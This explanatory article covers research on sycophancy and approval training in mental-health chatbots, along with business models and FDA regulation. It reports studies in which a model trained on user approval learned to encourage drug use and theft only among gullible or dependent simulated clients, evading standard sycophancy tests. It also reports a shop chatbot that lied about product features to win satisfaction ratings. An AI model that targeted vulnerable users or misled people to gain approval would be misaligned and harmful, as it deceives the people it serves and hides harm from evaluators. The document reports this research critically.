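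When every simulated client rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence and theft. Because it is unrealistic for every client to respond this way, the researchers then made most of them reward sound advice and left a small minority, as few as 2%, who rewarded encouragement. The background notes for this minority hinted that the client was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these clients and encourage their plans, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

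Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group is worth targeting. In an invented case, sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary clients and 20% of vulnerable ones, and encouragement earns one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of clients are vulnerable, the average approval is:

| What the chatbot does (invented figures) | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 78.8% |
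| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable clients | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2% |

The last version would look like a modest improvement of 1.4 points in an A/B test, even though vulnerable clients, who never received harmful advice before, now always receive it.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, reduced the harm only a little. The researchers also used another model to remove conversations that looked harmful before training. In the therapy setting, this filtered out most of the blatant cases, but the model could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change, and when only 2% of clients were vulnerable, they showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

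The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to three times larger, but the clients were all simulated. A language model told to act as a gullible client will reward bad advice because the researchers wrote it that way. Nobody knows how many real people would press thumbs-up for encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues reply that the number need not be large to matter, and their results support this. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to worry about a fraction well below 2%.

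### Rewarding engagement at Chai

Real users did take part in an earlier experiment at Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to keep people talking. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a smaller scoring model, trained on logs of past conversations, picked the one to send. The company used these reward scores only to select replies and did not retrain the chatbot itself.

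Chai tested three scoring models. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, which measures engagement. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, which is closer to satisfaction. The third predicted both. For thirty days, new users talked to a chatbot that used one of these models or to the same chatbot with no scoring model.

| What the scoring model rewarded | Change in conversation length | Change in users still returning on day 30 |
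|---|---|---|
| The user carries on writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

At Chai, rewarding continuation made conversations much longer, but rewarding acceptable replies, a signal of satisfaction, produced twice the gain in return visits. Of the two, rewarding satisfaction was the better way to retain users. This complicates the common view that only engagement targets are dangerous and pleasing people is harmless.

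The figures come from the company, and the manuscript still has "X%" in places where a number should be. But the retention gains are large compared with their stated margins of about 4.5 points. Chai did not measure whether the winning replies were more flattering or whether anybody felt better, and its customers came for entertainment. The experiment shows that even a crude reward can change how people use a chatbot within weeks, without altering the underlying model.

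### What sycophantic advice does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether agreement changes what people think and do. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or did not. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

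After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted some fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Believing the advice came from a human rather than a machine made no difference to these judgements.

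The researchers compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved, so they acknowledge that part of the gap may come from disapproval making people humbler rather than agreement making them more certain. They had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval.

Follow-up work by an overlapping team added a neutral chatbot as a comparison and found milder effects. In one study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. The study measured different outcomes from those Cheng's team measured, so it is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters a good deal.

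The same team then followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those given a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. By the end, users of the agreeable version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with real-life company than the neutral group, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20), though they spent no less time with other people.

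The economists Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. The chatbot then offered 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Its advice drew people with opposing leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. The biased advice still contained facts and objections that people had not thought of. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought them less close together but did not drive them apart.

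The two sets of results are compatible because the studies used different comparison groups. Cheng's participants did worse with a flattering adviser than with a frank one, while the economists' participants did better with a flattering adviser than with none. Whether a sycophantic chatbot harms someone in distress may therefore depend on whether it replaces a candid friend or having no one to talk to.

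Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic does not seem to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed people a banner warning that the sycophantic chatbot below it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Among 2,610 participants, the warning slightly lowered trust (d = −0.18 for trust in the chatbot's integrity). It did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to mend a quarrel.

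### From a quarrel to an illness

None of these trials specifically recruited people with depression, anxiety or psychosis. Cheng's team found no personal trait that clearly protected people in the live chat, and in the three-week study the effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties. Neither result shows what happens to someone with severe depression. The claim that approval training makes ill people worse is extrapolated from studies of quarrels, and its plausibility depends on the kind of belief involved.

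Telling a person with a delusion that their suspicion of a plot makes sense gives them outside support for it. Chatbots have given such replies to simulated patients, although a simulation cannot show that a real patient would have got worse.

Approval could plausibly worsen avoidance too. Someone who plans to skip a party, leave a job or stay in bed wants to hear that this is reasonable, and each escape brings relief that makes the next one more likely. The three-week study came close to testing this, because its topics included neglected sleep and unhealthy ways of coping. Users of the agreeable version felt better after each conversation and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, but by the end their general emotional wellbeing was no different from that of the other groups. Three weeks may be too short to see harm in a mostly healthy sample, but the trial does not support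 a claim of rapid decline.

A chatbot's response to hopelessness is harder to predict, because agreeing with a user who writes "I ruin everything" would confirm the thought, while flattering them would mean denying it. Cheng's team counts both agreement with a claim and affirmation of the person as sycophancy, so a model trained to please might well dispute a user's self-hating statements. It would be more likely to go along with decisions that follow from the self-hatred, such as cancelling an appointment because there is no point.

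### The OpenAI and MIT study

People often cite *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that heavy use of ChatGPT makes users lonely. In this trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 American adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

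People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. These results are adjusted for each person's starting scores.

But participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. Two people might begin equally lonely, but in the second week one of them goes through a break-up, feels worse, and spends her evenings talking to ChatGPT. She would finish the month lonelier than the other person and with more time spent on ChatGPT, even if the chatbot did her no harm or even helped her. Adjusting for loneliness on day one cannot remove this bias, because the break-up came later.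 *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint statement by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, describes the findings on extended use as correlational, not causal.

The randomised comparison points, if anything, the other way. People randomly assigned the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for those assigned text, yet the joint statement reports no worse outcomes with the voice. This is only a rough check, because voice differs from text in many ways besides holding people's attention, and a couple of extra minutes a day is a small increase. But if each added minute did much damage, some of it should have shown up in the outcomes.

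The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, and the season could explain both changes. Kirk and colleagues had a better comparison, a second group of 1,506 people from the same pool who had a single conversation and returned a month later. Compared with this group, people who talked to the chatbot every weekday showed no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health.

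Average results may hide serious harm to a small number of people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's companion report (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to scan more than three million conversations for signs of emotional attachment, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. A trial of a thousand volunteers chatting for five minutes a day could easily miss serious harm to a few such users.

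### Warmth is also part of good therapy

A therapist would object that much of this makes validation sound like a fault. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between client and therapist, is widely recognised as one of the strongest predictors of how well therapy goes. People who feel judged say less and leave sooner. On this view, it is valuable for a chatbot to learn warmth from ratings, and one trained only to correct its users would drive away those who most need help.

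The objection is right about warmth, but an alliance requires more than an emotional bond. The therapist and client must also agree on the goals of the work and the tasks that lead there, though the therapist need not agree with everything the client believes. A client who panics on buses and her therapist can agree that she wants to travel to work again and that she will ride for one stop this week, while disagreeing completely about whether the bus is dangerous. The ride will also be unpleasant. Steenstra and colleagues point out that distress, such as that of facing a painful memory, can be a necessary part of recovery. A poor rating after a hard session is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong.

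Validation accepts a feeling and the reasons for it, while sycophancy endorses the conclusion or plan regardless of its merits. Telling someone "Of course you dread opening those letters" is validation, but adding "You're right to leave them" is sycophancy. One test for sycophancy is whether the advice would reverse if the user had favored the opposite choice on the same facts.

One of Cheng's experiments varied the tone and content of replies independently for 804 people. Some replies were warm and informal and others were flat and machine-like, and half of each kind took the user's side. Taking the user's side changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Warmth had no detectable effect on either. This suggests that a chatbot can disagree kindly without losing the benefit of disagreement.

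*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites an experiment in which models trained to be warm and empathic also became more sycophantic. Feeling understood by a chatbot also does not seem to have all the effects of feeling understood by a person. In the three-week study, users of the agreeable version felt steadily more understood by it, but they became no humbler about their own opinions and felt no better understood by the people around them.

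### How current models score

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts. The eleven included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced, so these numbers describe the recent past better than they describe the models people use today.

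The broadest measurement of newer systems is by Conlon and Schwardmann, who sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each decision appeared twice, with the user leaning one way and then the other. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time. Kirk and colleagues did find that models were becoming friendlier, at least until 2025, with relationship-seeking behaviour rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models released from 2023 onwards.

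Such scores probably understate what a distressed user encounters. *Sweet Talkers* cites research by Kim and Khashabi showing that models give way more readily when challenged in conversation than when the challenge is presented as an evaluation task. An average over standard messages also hides the pattern in the simulated therapy experiment, where the model misled only the clients who seemed dependent on it. To detect that pattern, a tester would have to send each message twice, once as a user who sounds robust and once as a user who sounds alone and easily led, and compare the advice.

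## What are purpose-built tools designed to achieve?

The maker of a purpose-built tool can decide on clinical grounds what a good reply is, and can give no weight to users' approval. Not every maker uses that freedom, and some leave much of the decision to the company whose model they rent. Makers also need money to run the software, so investors, employers and insurers can pressure them to pursue growth.

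### Four ways to build one

Woebot, like the early Wysa, was scripted. As late as 2023, according to Harvard D3's *Woebot*, conversation designers and mental health experts approved every message in advance, and AI only helped the program learn users' problems and habits of speech. A good reply in such a system must also fit what the user has just written, which the experts cannot check in advance. If the program mistakes a message about a funeral for ordinary work stress, a grieving person gets an exercise on deadlines. But a fixed script cannot become more flattering over time, because it is not trained to produce the replies that users like.

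A cheaper method is to give a general-purpose model a system prompt and a session structure, as ChatMind does. The prompt might instruct the model to use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats anxiety and low mood by changing habits of thought and behaviour. A session might begin with a mood check, then move to one problem, an exercise and a task for the week. The designer's instructions define a good reply, but they have to override whatever habits the model learned from the original developer's reward signals, and they have to do so in every reply. When the developer replaces the model, the tool may behave differently under the same instructions.

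At Dartmouth, the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began work on Therabot in 2019. Their early models were trained on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, and gave unsafe or ineffective replies. Jacobson described the failure to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Forum posts could cause such replies because a model that learns to continue them also picks up the forum's habits, including commiseration. The team therefore had experts write CBT dialogues and trained the model on those.

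For Therabot, a good reply resembles what these experts would write to a patient in the same situation, whether or not the user likes it. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz imagines a patient who leaves a session with an assignment to face something frightening and has the chatbot as a guide. The patient may resent the prompting, but an expert can still include it in the training dialogues.

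Slingshot AI used the kind of material that had disappointed the Dartmouth team, but added a second stage of training. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of them Slingshot staff, report in *Beyond Simulations* that the company pretrained Ash's model on psychotherapy data with patients' identities removed, then fine-tuned it on expert annotations. Pretraining on therapy sessions teaches a model how both good and poor therapists talk, so the annotations have to teach it which replies the experts consider good.

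Radical Ventures, an investor in Slingshot, says in *Slingshot AI* that Ash learns from every conversation through reinforcement, based on what helps users change their behaviour in the long term. In their description of the model, Stamatis and colleagues mention only the expert annotations as a source of feedback. If users' conversations do supply a reward, what Ash learns depends heavily on how Slingshot measures long-term change, which is much harder to track than return visits.

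### How Ash responds to suicide risk

Ash has two parallel systems for handling the risk of suicide and self-injury, one of which is the conversational model itself. Slingshot trained the model to recognise this risk. When the risk exceeds a certain threshold, the model directs the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 lifeline in the United States.

The other system reads only the user's messages, not the model's replies or internal workings. It starts with a fast classifier, which turns each message into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Slingshot trained the classifier on real usage instead of examples invented by developers. It also tuned the classifier for high recall, to catch nearly every risky message even if it also flagged many harmless ones. A slower language model, the verifier, then checks the flagged messages.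 Slingshot tuned it for precision, so that most of the risks it confirms are real.

Suppose users send 10,000 messages, of which 20 express real risk. The classifier catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,980. The verifier keeps 95% of the real cases it receives and rejects 98% of the false ones.

| Stage (invented figures) | Risky messages flagged, out of 20 | Harmless messages flagged, out of 9,980 | Share of flags that are real |
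|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 19 | 299 | 6% |
| Classifier, then verifier | 18 | 6 | 75% |

Users would soon ignore a warning that was wrong 94% of the time, so the verifier is worth having even though it results in one more missed case. However, it can only discard the classifier's flags, so it cannot catch messages the classifier failed to flag.

When the verifier confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and direct routes to human help. Ash also enters a "risk mitigation mode", in which the model's replies are monitored more closely for safety, for up to five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first. The conversational model does not control the banner, so a user who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago may see it while Ash replies appropriately about the past.

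Two systems are safer than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each missed one in ten risky messages and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. But both may miss a message like "everyone will manage fine without me" for the same reason, so the true figure would be higher.

The classifier detects only suicide and self-injury risk, so a user who describes a delusion would have to rely on the conversational model alone. The banner also leaves the user to decide what to do next. In the Therabot trial, by contrast, staff monitored every message in near real time and intervened when needed. That is feasible in a trial but very expensive for a free app with hundreds of thousands of users.

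### Who pays

Ash is free to use. Slingshot had raised $93 million from investors and tested the app with 50,000 people by the time it released it in July 2025, according to Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*. Simplify's *Slingshot AI*, a profile for job seekers, reports 500,000 users and lists pilot projects of six to twelve months with insurers, care providers and employers. A company funded this way has to show investors a growing audience before it has much revenue, which makes it more like the early ChatGPT than like a clinic.

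Limbic, a London company, sells to health plans and care providers. Its web page *The most proven AI in mental healthcare* advertises better access, faster care and improved outcomes. Its newest service, Unpacked, offers American patients CBT in 20-minute telephone calls with an AI voice. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, will pay for it through its ACCESS programme, which rewards providers for patients' results. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic set up its own medical group so that a clinician is responsible for each patient and the company can take on the financial risk if patients don't improve.

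Because Limbic is paid by results under that arrangement, an extra month of pleasant conversation costs it money. Payment by results can tempt a company to enrol people who were likely to recover anyway, but it doesn't reward the company for keeping them talking.

Most insurers do not yet pay for chatbots that work without a clinician. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, told the FDA's advisers that insurers want measurable outcomes, lasting engagement and lower costs. They worry that people soon stop using most digital tools, and that generative AI will keep people engaged without clinical value. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute added that, in her institute's reviews, self-guided tools generally produced net savings, while tools that combined software with human care raised total spending. An insurer that considered only its budget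 would therefore prefer self-guided tools.

Some founders do not find a business model they can accept. The founder of Yara, a therapy app, closed it in 2025 after deciding that it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. The company had run out of money in July, and although a venture capital fund was interested, he was reluctant to ask for investment while he had these doubts. He told Fortune (2025) that the problem was "too big for a small startup to tackle on its own".

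### Engagement and drop-out

Companies report a mix of outcomes as success. Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* lists a bond with users comparable to the bond between patients and human therapists, and notes that users filled in 77% of their questionnaires outside clinic hours. Both results might interest a hospital manager, but neither is a change in symptoms. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Slingshot AI News & Updates* reports that Slingshot has publicised symptom results from a ten-week study with partners at New York University, along with less loneliness and progress on personal goals.

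Drop-out can make any of these figures look better than they are. In an invented case, 1,000 people with depression start using an app, and after eight weeks 100 are still there. Those 100 have improved by 6 points on the PHQ-9, and the 900 who left by 1 point. The company can truthfully report that its active users improved by 6 points, but the average for everyone who started is

(100 × 6 + 900 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.5 points

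and some of that would have happened without the app. The people who stayed may also have stayed because they were getting better.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, wants makers of mental health apps to compete on privacy, safety and efficacy. After giving evidence to a congressional committee in November 2025, he told Clegg (2025), in *Feasible but Fragile*, that they had already competed on clicks and engagement. He said the apps became neither safer nor more effective, and that this competition "kind of destroyed the market". Without enforceable standards, he expects the companies with the largest marketing budgets to win again.

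Torous gave no figures in that interview, and he has a stake in the remedy because his team is building MindBench.ai, a public set of benchmarks for mental health chatbots. Still, his account fits what Karlin heard from insurers. The industry had pursued engagement for a decade, but few people kept using its products.

Developers argue that software can't treat people who don't use it. Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that digital tools often fail because of poor engagement, and he counted Therabot's high engagement among its strengths. This is a fair point, since a patient who quits CBT after one session has not really had the treatment. Woebot could prompt its users at different times of day to talk about how they felt, which may serve the patient, the company or both. The better test is whether people do the exercises and eventually need the tool less, which daily user counts alone don't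 measure.

Thomas Hull of Slingshot told the committee that unmet need is already driving people to generative AI, and that a well-designed model can do real good at low risk. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, points to how his company earns money, and hopes Medicare's programme will be the first of many in which insurers pay "for outcomes delivered, not services rendered". Harper answers Torous more directly because payment by outcome changes the incentive, whereas Hull's argument concerns safety and need.

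### How a legal claim shapes a product

Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims it does. For its November 2025 meeting, the FDA defined a "digital mental health medical device" as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). An app marketed as a treatment for an anxiety disorder meets that definition. The same app marketed as a way to manage stress can qualify as a low-risk wellness product, which mostly needs no review. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), published on a wellness app's site, explains that the FDA kept this distinction when it revised its wellness guidance on 6 January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker makes no mental health claims is even less likely to need review.

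Whether a company sells its product as a treatment or a wellness tool affects what it has reason to measure. To sell a treatment, a company must name a condition, choose a clinical outcome and show an improvement in a well-controlled trial. Then it has to keep the software close to the version it tested, or agree with the FDA in advance on how it may change. A wellness company can update its model every week and judge each update by retention. It also has a reason to avoid mentioning depression scores in its advertising, because a promise to lower them would sound like a treatment claim.

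Slingshot has used the language of both therapy and wellness to describe Ash. In July 2025 it introduced Ash as "the first AI designed for therapy". In November, Hull described Ash to the FDA's advisers as an app for stress and relationship difficulties and argued that generative AI wellness products should remain in the low-risk category. When Torous, who sat on the committee, asked how users would know the difference, Hull replied that Ash tells them repeatedly that it cannot diagnose and that they must combine it with professional care. Users who came for therapy may not take much notice of these reminders.

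The same ambiguity has arisen in Britain, where Slingshot withdrew Ash in January 2026 over concerns about medical device rules, according to the company profile *Slingshot AI*. Limbic instead had its software certified as a Class IIa medical device, a category that requires outside assessment. The rules still allowed AI into British mental health care, but they favoured a company that sells to health services and is willing to document its product.

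Users pay less attention to the distinction than lawyers do. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reported that people treated an app as a therapist although it wasn't designed for suicide prevention, which made its chief executive nervous. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, told the FDA's advisers that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The app's legal status does not change when that happens.

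### Woebot's closure

Woebot Health retired its chatbot on 30 June 2025, eight years after launching it on Facebook Messenger. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*).

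The Woebot app that closed was a nonprescription tool that had operated for years without FDA clearance, as the company openly said, although people often blame regulation for the closure of a good product. In 2021 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to a separate Woebot product for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). That designation is meant to speed up review and is not an approval.

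The requirements therefore mainly affected Woebot's plans to become an authorised treatment, perhaps one that used a large language model. In 2023, the company had begun research on adding one. Meanwhile, general assistants offered fluent conversation for free, without claims to treat any condition. A scripted chatbot would have struggled to compete with them under any regulator, so Darcy's explanation is probably true but incomplete. The closure also shows a drawback of the wellness exemption, because Woebot tried to prove its product worked and so took on costs that its least careful competitors avoided.

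### The FDA since November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its digital health advisers how it should judge generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the outset that the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools, which left ChatGPT largely outside the discussion. The agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. When Moen checked again in late September 2026, the list had grown to 1,614 devices and still included no generative AI device for mental health.

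The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list. They also wanted evidence beyond PHQ-9 scores, including how well patients function in daily life and how often the software misses a safety problem. They preferred testing to begin under clinicians' supervision. They said companies should watch for overuse after release, whereas companies that make consumer apps would normally report heavy use as a success.

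Committee members considered over-the-counter versions much riskier, especially one that would diagnose depression on its own. A version for depressed children alarmed them most. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," Bhatt said, according to Law360.

The FDA has since opened one supervised route to patients, a pilot called TEMPO. Under it, the agency can let a company offer an unauthorised device within Medicare's ACCESS programme if clinicians oversee the care and the company collects data on patients' outcomes. Companies get a temporary exemption, and the agency expects them to apply for authorisation eventually, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. In August 2026 it admitted Limbic and SonderMind, a Denver company with an app to accompany therapy or medication. SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis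 or post-traumatic stress disorder, MedTech Dive reported. General assistants such as ChatGPT have no such entry requirements, so people excluded from a supervised tool can still use them.

The FDA is at an early stage of developing a wider policy. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes to sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that treats depression with no clinician involved would presumably rank high on both. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the two-part scheme but wants refinements. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had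 received hundreds of comments by 3 November. The discussion paper is not binding. The FDA also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, but it had no publication date when Moen checked.

### What psychologists and doctors are asking for

The American Psychological Association wants regulators to consider how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it. Its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) tells the public not to rely on either general chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment, though it accepts that they may be useful alongside a therapist. It calls for evidence-based standards for each category of tool "regardless of intent", a new or joint approach by federal agencies to fill the gaps in FDA oversight, and a law against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The first request is the most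 far-reaching because it would apply mental health standards to ChatGPT even though OpenAI has never offered therapy.

In 2026, the American Medical Association sent letters to three congressional groups asking lawmakers to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions unless the FDA reviews them as medical devices, Healthcare Dive reported. It also asked for a clearer definition of a wellness product, ongoing safety checks, detection of suicidal thoughts and limits on advertising. Its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that well-designed, purpose-built tools could help patients who struggle to get care.

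The doctors' approach would leave companies a familiar loophole, since they could still call their chatbots wellness tools unless the FDA defined that category more narrowly. The psychologists' approach would close the loophole but is harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide how much emotional conversation turns a homework helper into a mental health product. The answer could change within a single chat.

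The FDA has not given either association what it asked for, and in November it was still gathering views. Some states have passed their own laws. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI for therapeutic decisions, and California required chatbot developers to monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. App developers and mental health advocates told Shastri that these piecemeal state laws were not enough.

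## Can a chatbot be trained to improve wellbeing instead of approval?

A developer could in principle reward a model when users' symptoms improve, regardless of whether they like its replies. But symptom scores are a very poor training signal, so developers of both kinds of chatbot mostly use assessments of the replies as a substitute.

### Why a PHQ-9 score makes a poor reward

A hypothetical user scores 14 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, receives 400 replies from a chatbot over eight weeks, and then scores 9. In week two, the chatbot suggested seeing a doctor, who prescribed an antidepressant. In week four, it told her that her friends were probably tired of hearing from her. In week six, her sister moved back to town. The training software receives only her 5-point improvement, so it has to credit every reply equally, at 5 / 400 = 0.0125 points each. Training therefore makes the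 chatbot slightly more likely to repeat both the advice to see a doctor and the remark about her friends.

With enough users these errors average out, because people who got the cruel remark would do slightly worse than people who didn't. But it takes a great many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

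n = 15.7 × (s / Δ)²

people in each group, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose s is 6 and one kind of reply changes the final score by 0.05 points. Then n is about 226,000. For a whole new version of the chatbot that lowers the average score by 1 point, n is about 565. A clinical outcome is therefore much better suited to choosing between two finished versions than to training either of them. A large company could run that comparison with volunteers, though it would have to wait weeks for the answer and ask people for health information.

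The score also depends on what people report about themselves, and training can change what they report without changing the illness. A chatbot might be especially cheering on the day the questionnaire arrives. It might irritate its most depressed users until they leave, which would improve the average among those who stay to answer. Avoidance can also lower anxiety scores. A man who is afraid of buses will have a calmer fortnight if he stays at home, so a chatbot that helped him avoid everything he fears could lower his GAD-7 score even as he did less and less.

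### Clinicians, rules and penalties

A clinician can read a conversation in minutes and mark the chatbot's reply as good or bad, or write a better one. Engineers then turn these judgements into training examples or a reward, so the training signal reflects a professional's opinion about what will help instead of the user's wish for agreement. But professionals also disagree with each other. When psychiatrists and psychologists scored replies to people in serious distress for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If each of them had approved half the replies, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, which would put their actual agreement about halfway between chance and full agreement.

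Written rules are cheaper to apply because a second model can score replies against them, millions of times if necessary. OpenAI's rules tell ChatGPT to respect users' relationships with other people, to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and to notice indirect signs of suicide risk. Outsiders can read and criticise such rules, which they can't do with a reward learned from clicks. But a rule can work badly in cases its author didn't foresee. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should help the user weigh the pros and cons. That is sensible for most unhappy couples, but it is a poor response to a woman whose boyfriend hits her.

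A third substitute keeps the approval signal and subtracts a penalty for sycophancy or for encouraging emotional reliance. In the earlier example of the man about to resign, the cheering reply scored 0.70 and the cautious one 0.60 when the two signals had equal weight. Any penalty above 0.10 on the cheering reply would put the cautious one ahead. If the detector catches only half of the flattering replies, the penalty must exceed 0.20 for the same average effect. A detector that mistakes warmth for flattery will also make the model colder, and engineers may not notice until users complain.

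### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Users could also rate advice once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated version of this idea in *RLHS*. They argue that a rating at the end of a chat depends partly on the user's guess about whether the advice will work. The chatbot can influence that guess, so training on immediate ratings rewards it for raising false hopes. A rating given in hindsight can be based on the outcome instead.

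Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people suffer from bad advice to collect their ratings. The researchers therefore had a language model simulate what happened after the user acted. Their design allows the simulator to run without access to the chat, in which case the chatbot gains nothing by describing an option too favourably, even if the simulator sometimes predicts the wrong outcome.

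The researchers' main setting was a shop. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcome, and two much smaller Llama models played the shop assistant. For each task, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise its score, or "true utility", was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

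When the researchers trained Llama 2 on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily and true utility fell below zero. In one test, the resulting chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution he wanted, though neither did. The version trained with hindsight told him that none of the three had it. Restaurant recommendations and course advice produced the same pattern.

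Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
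| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

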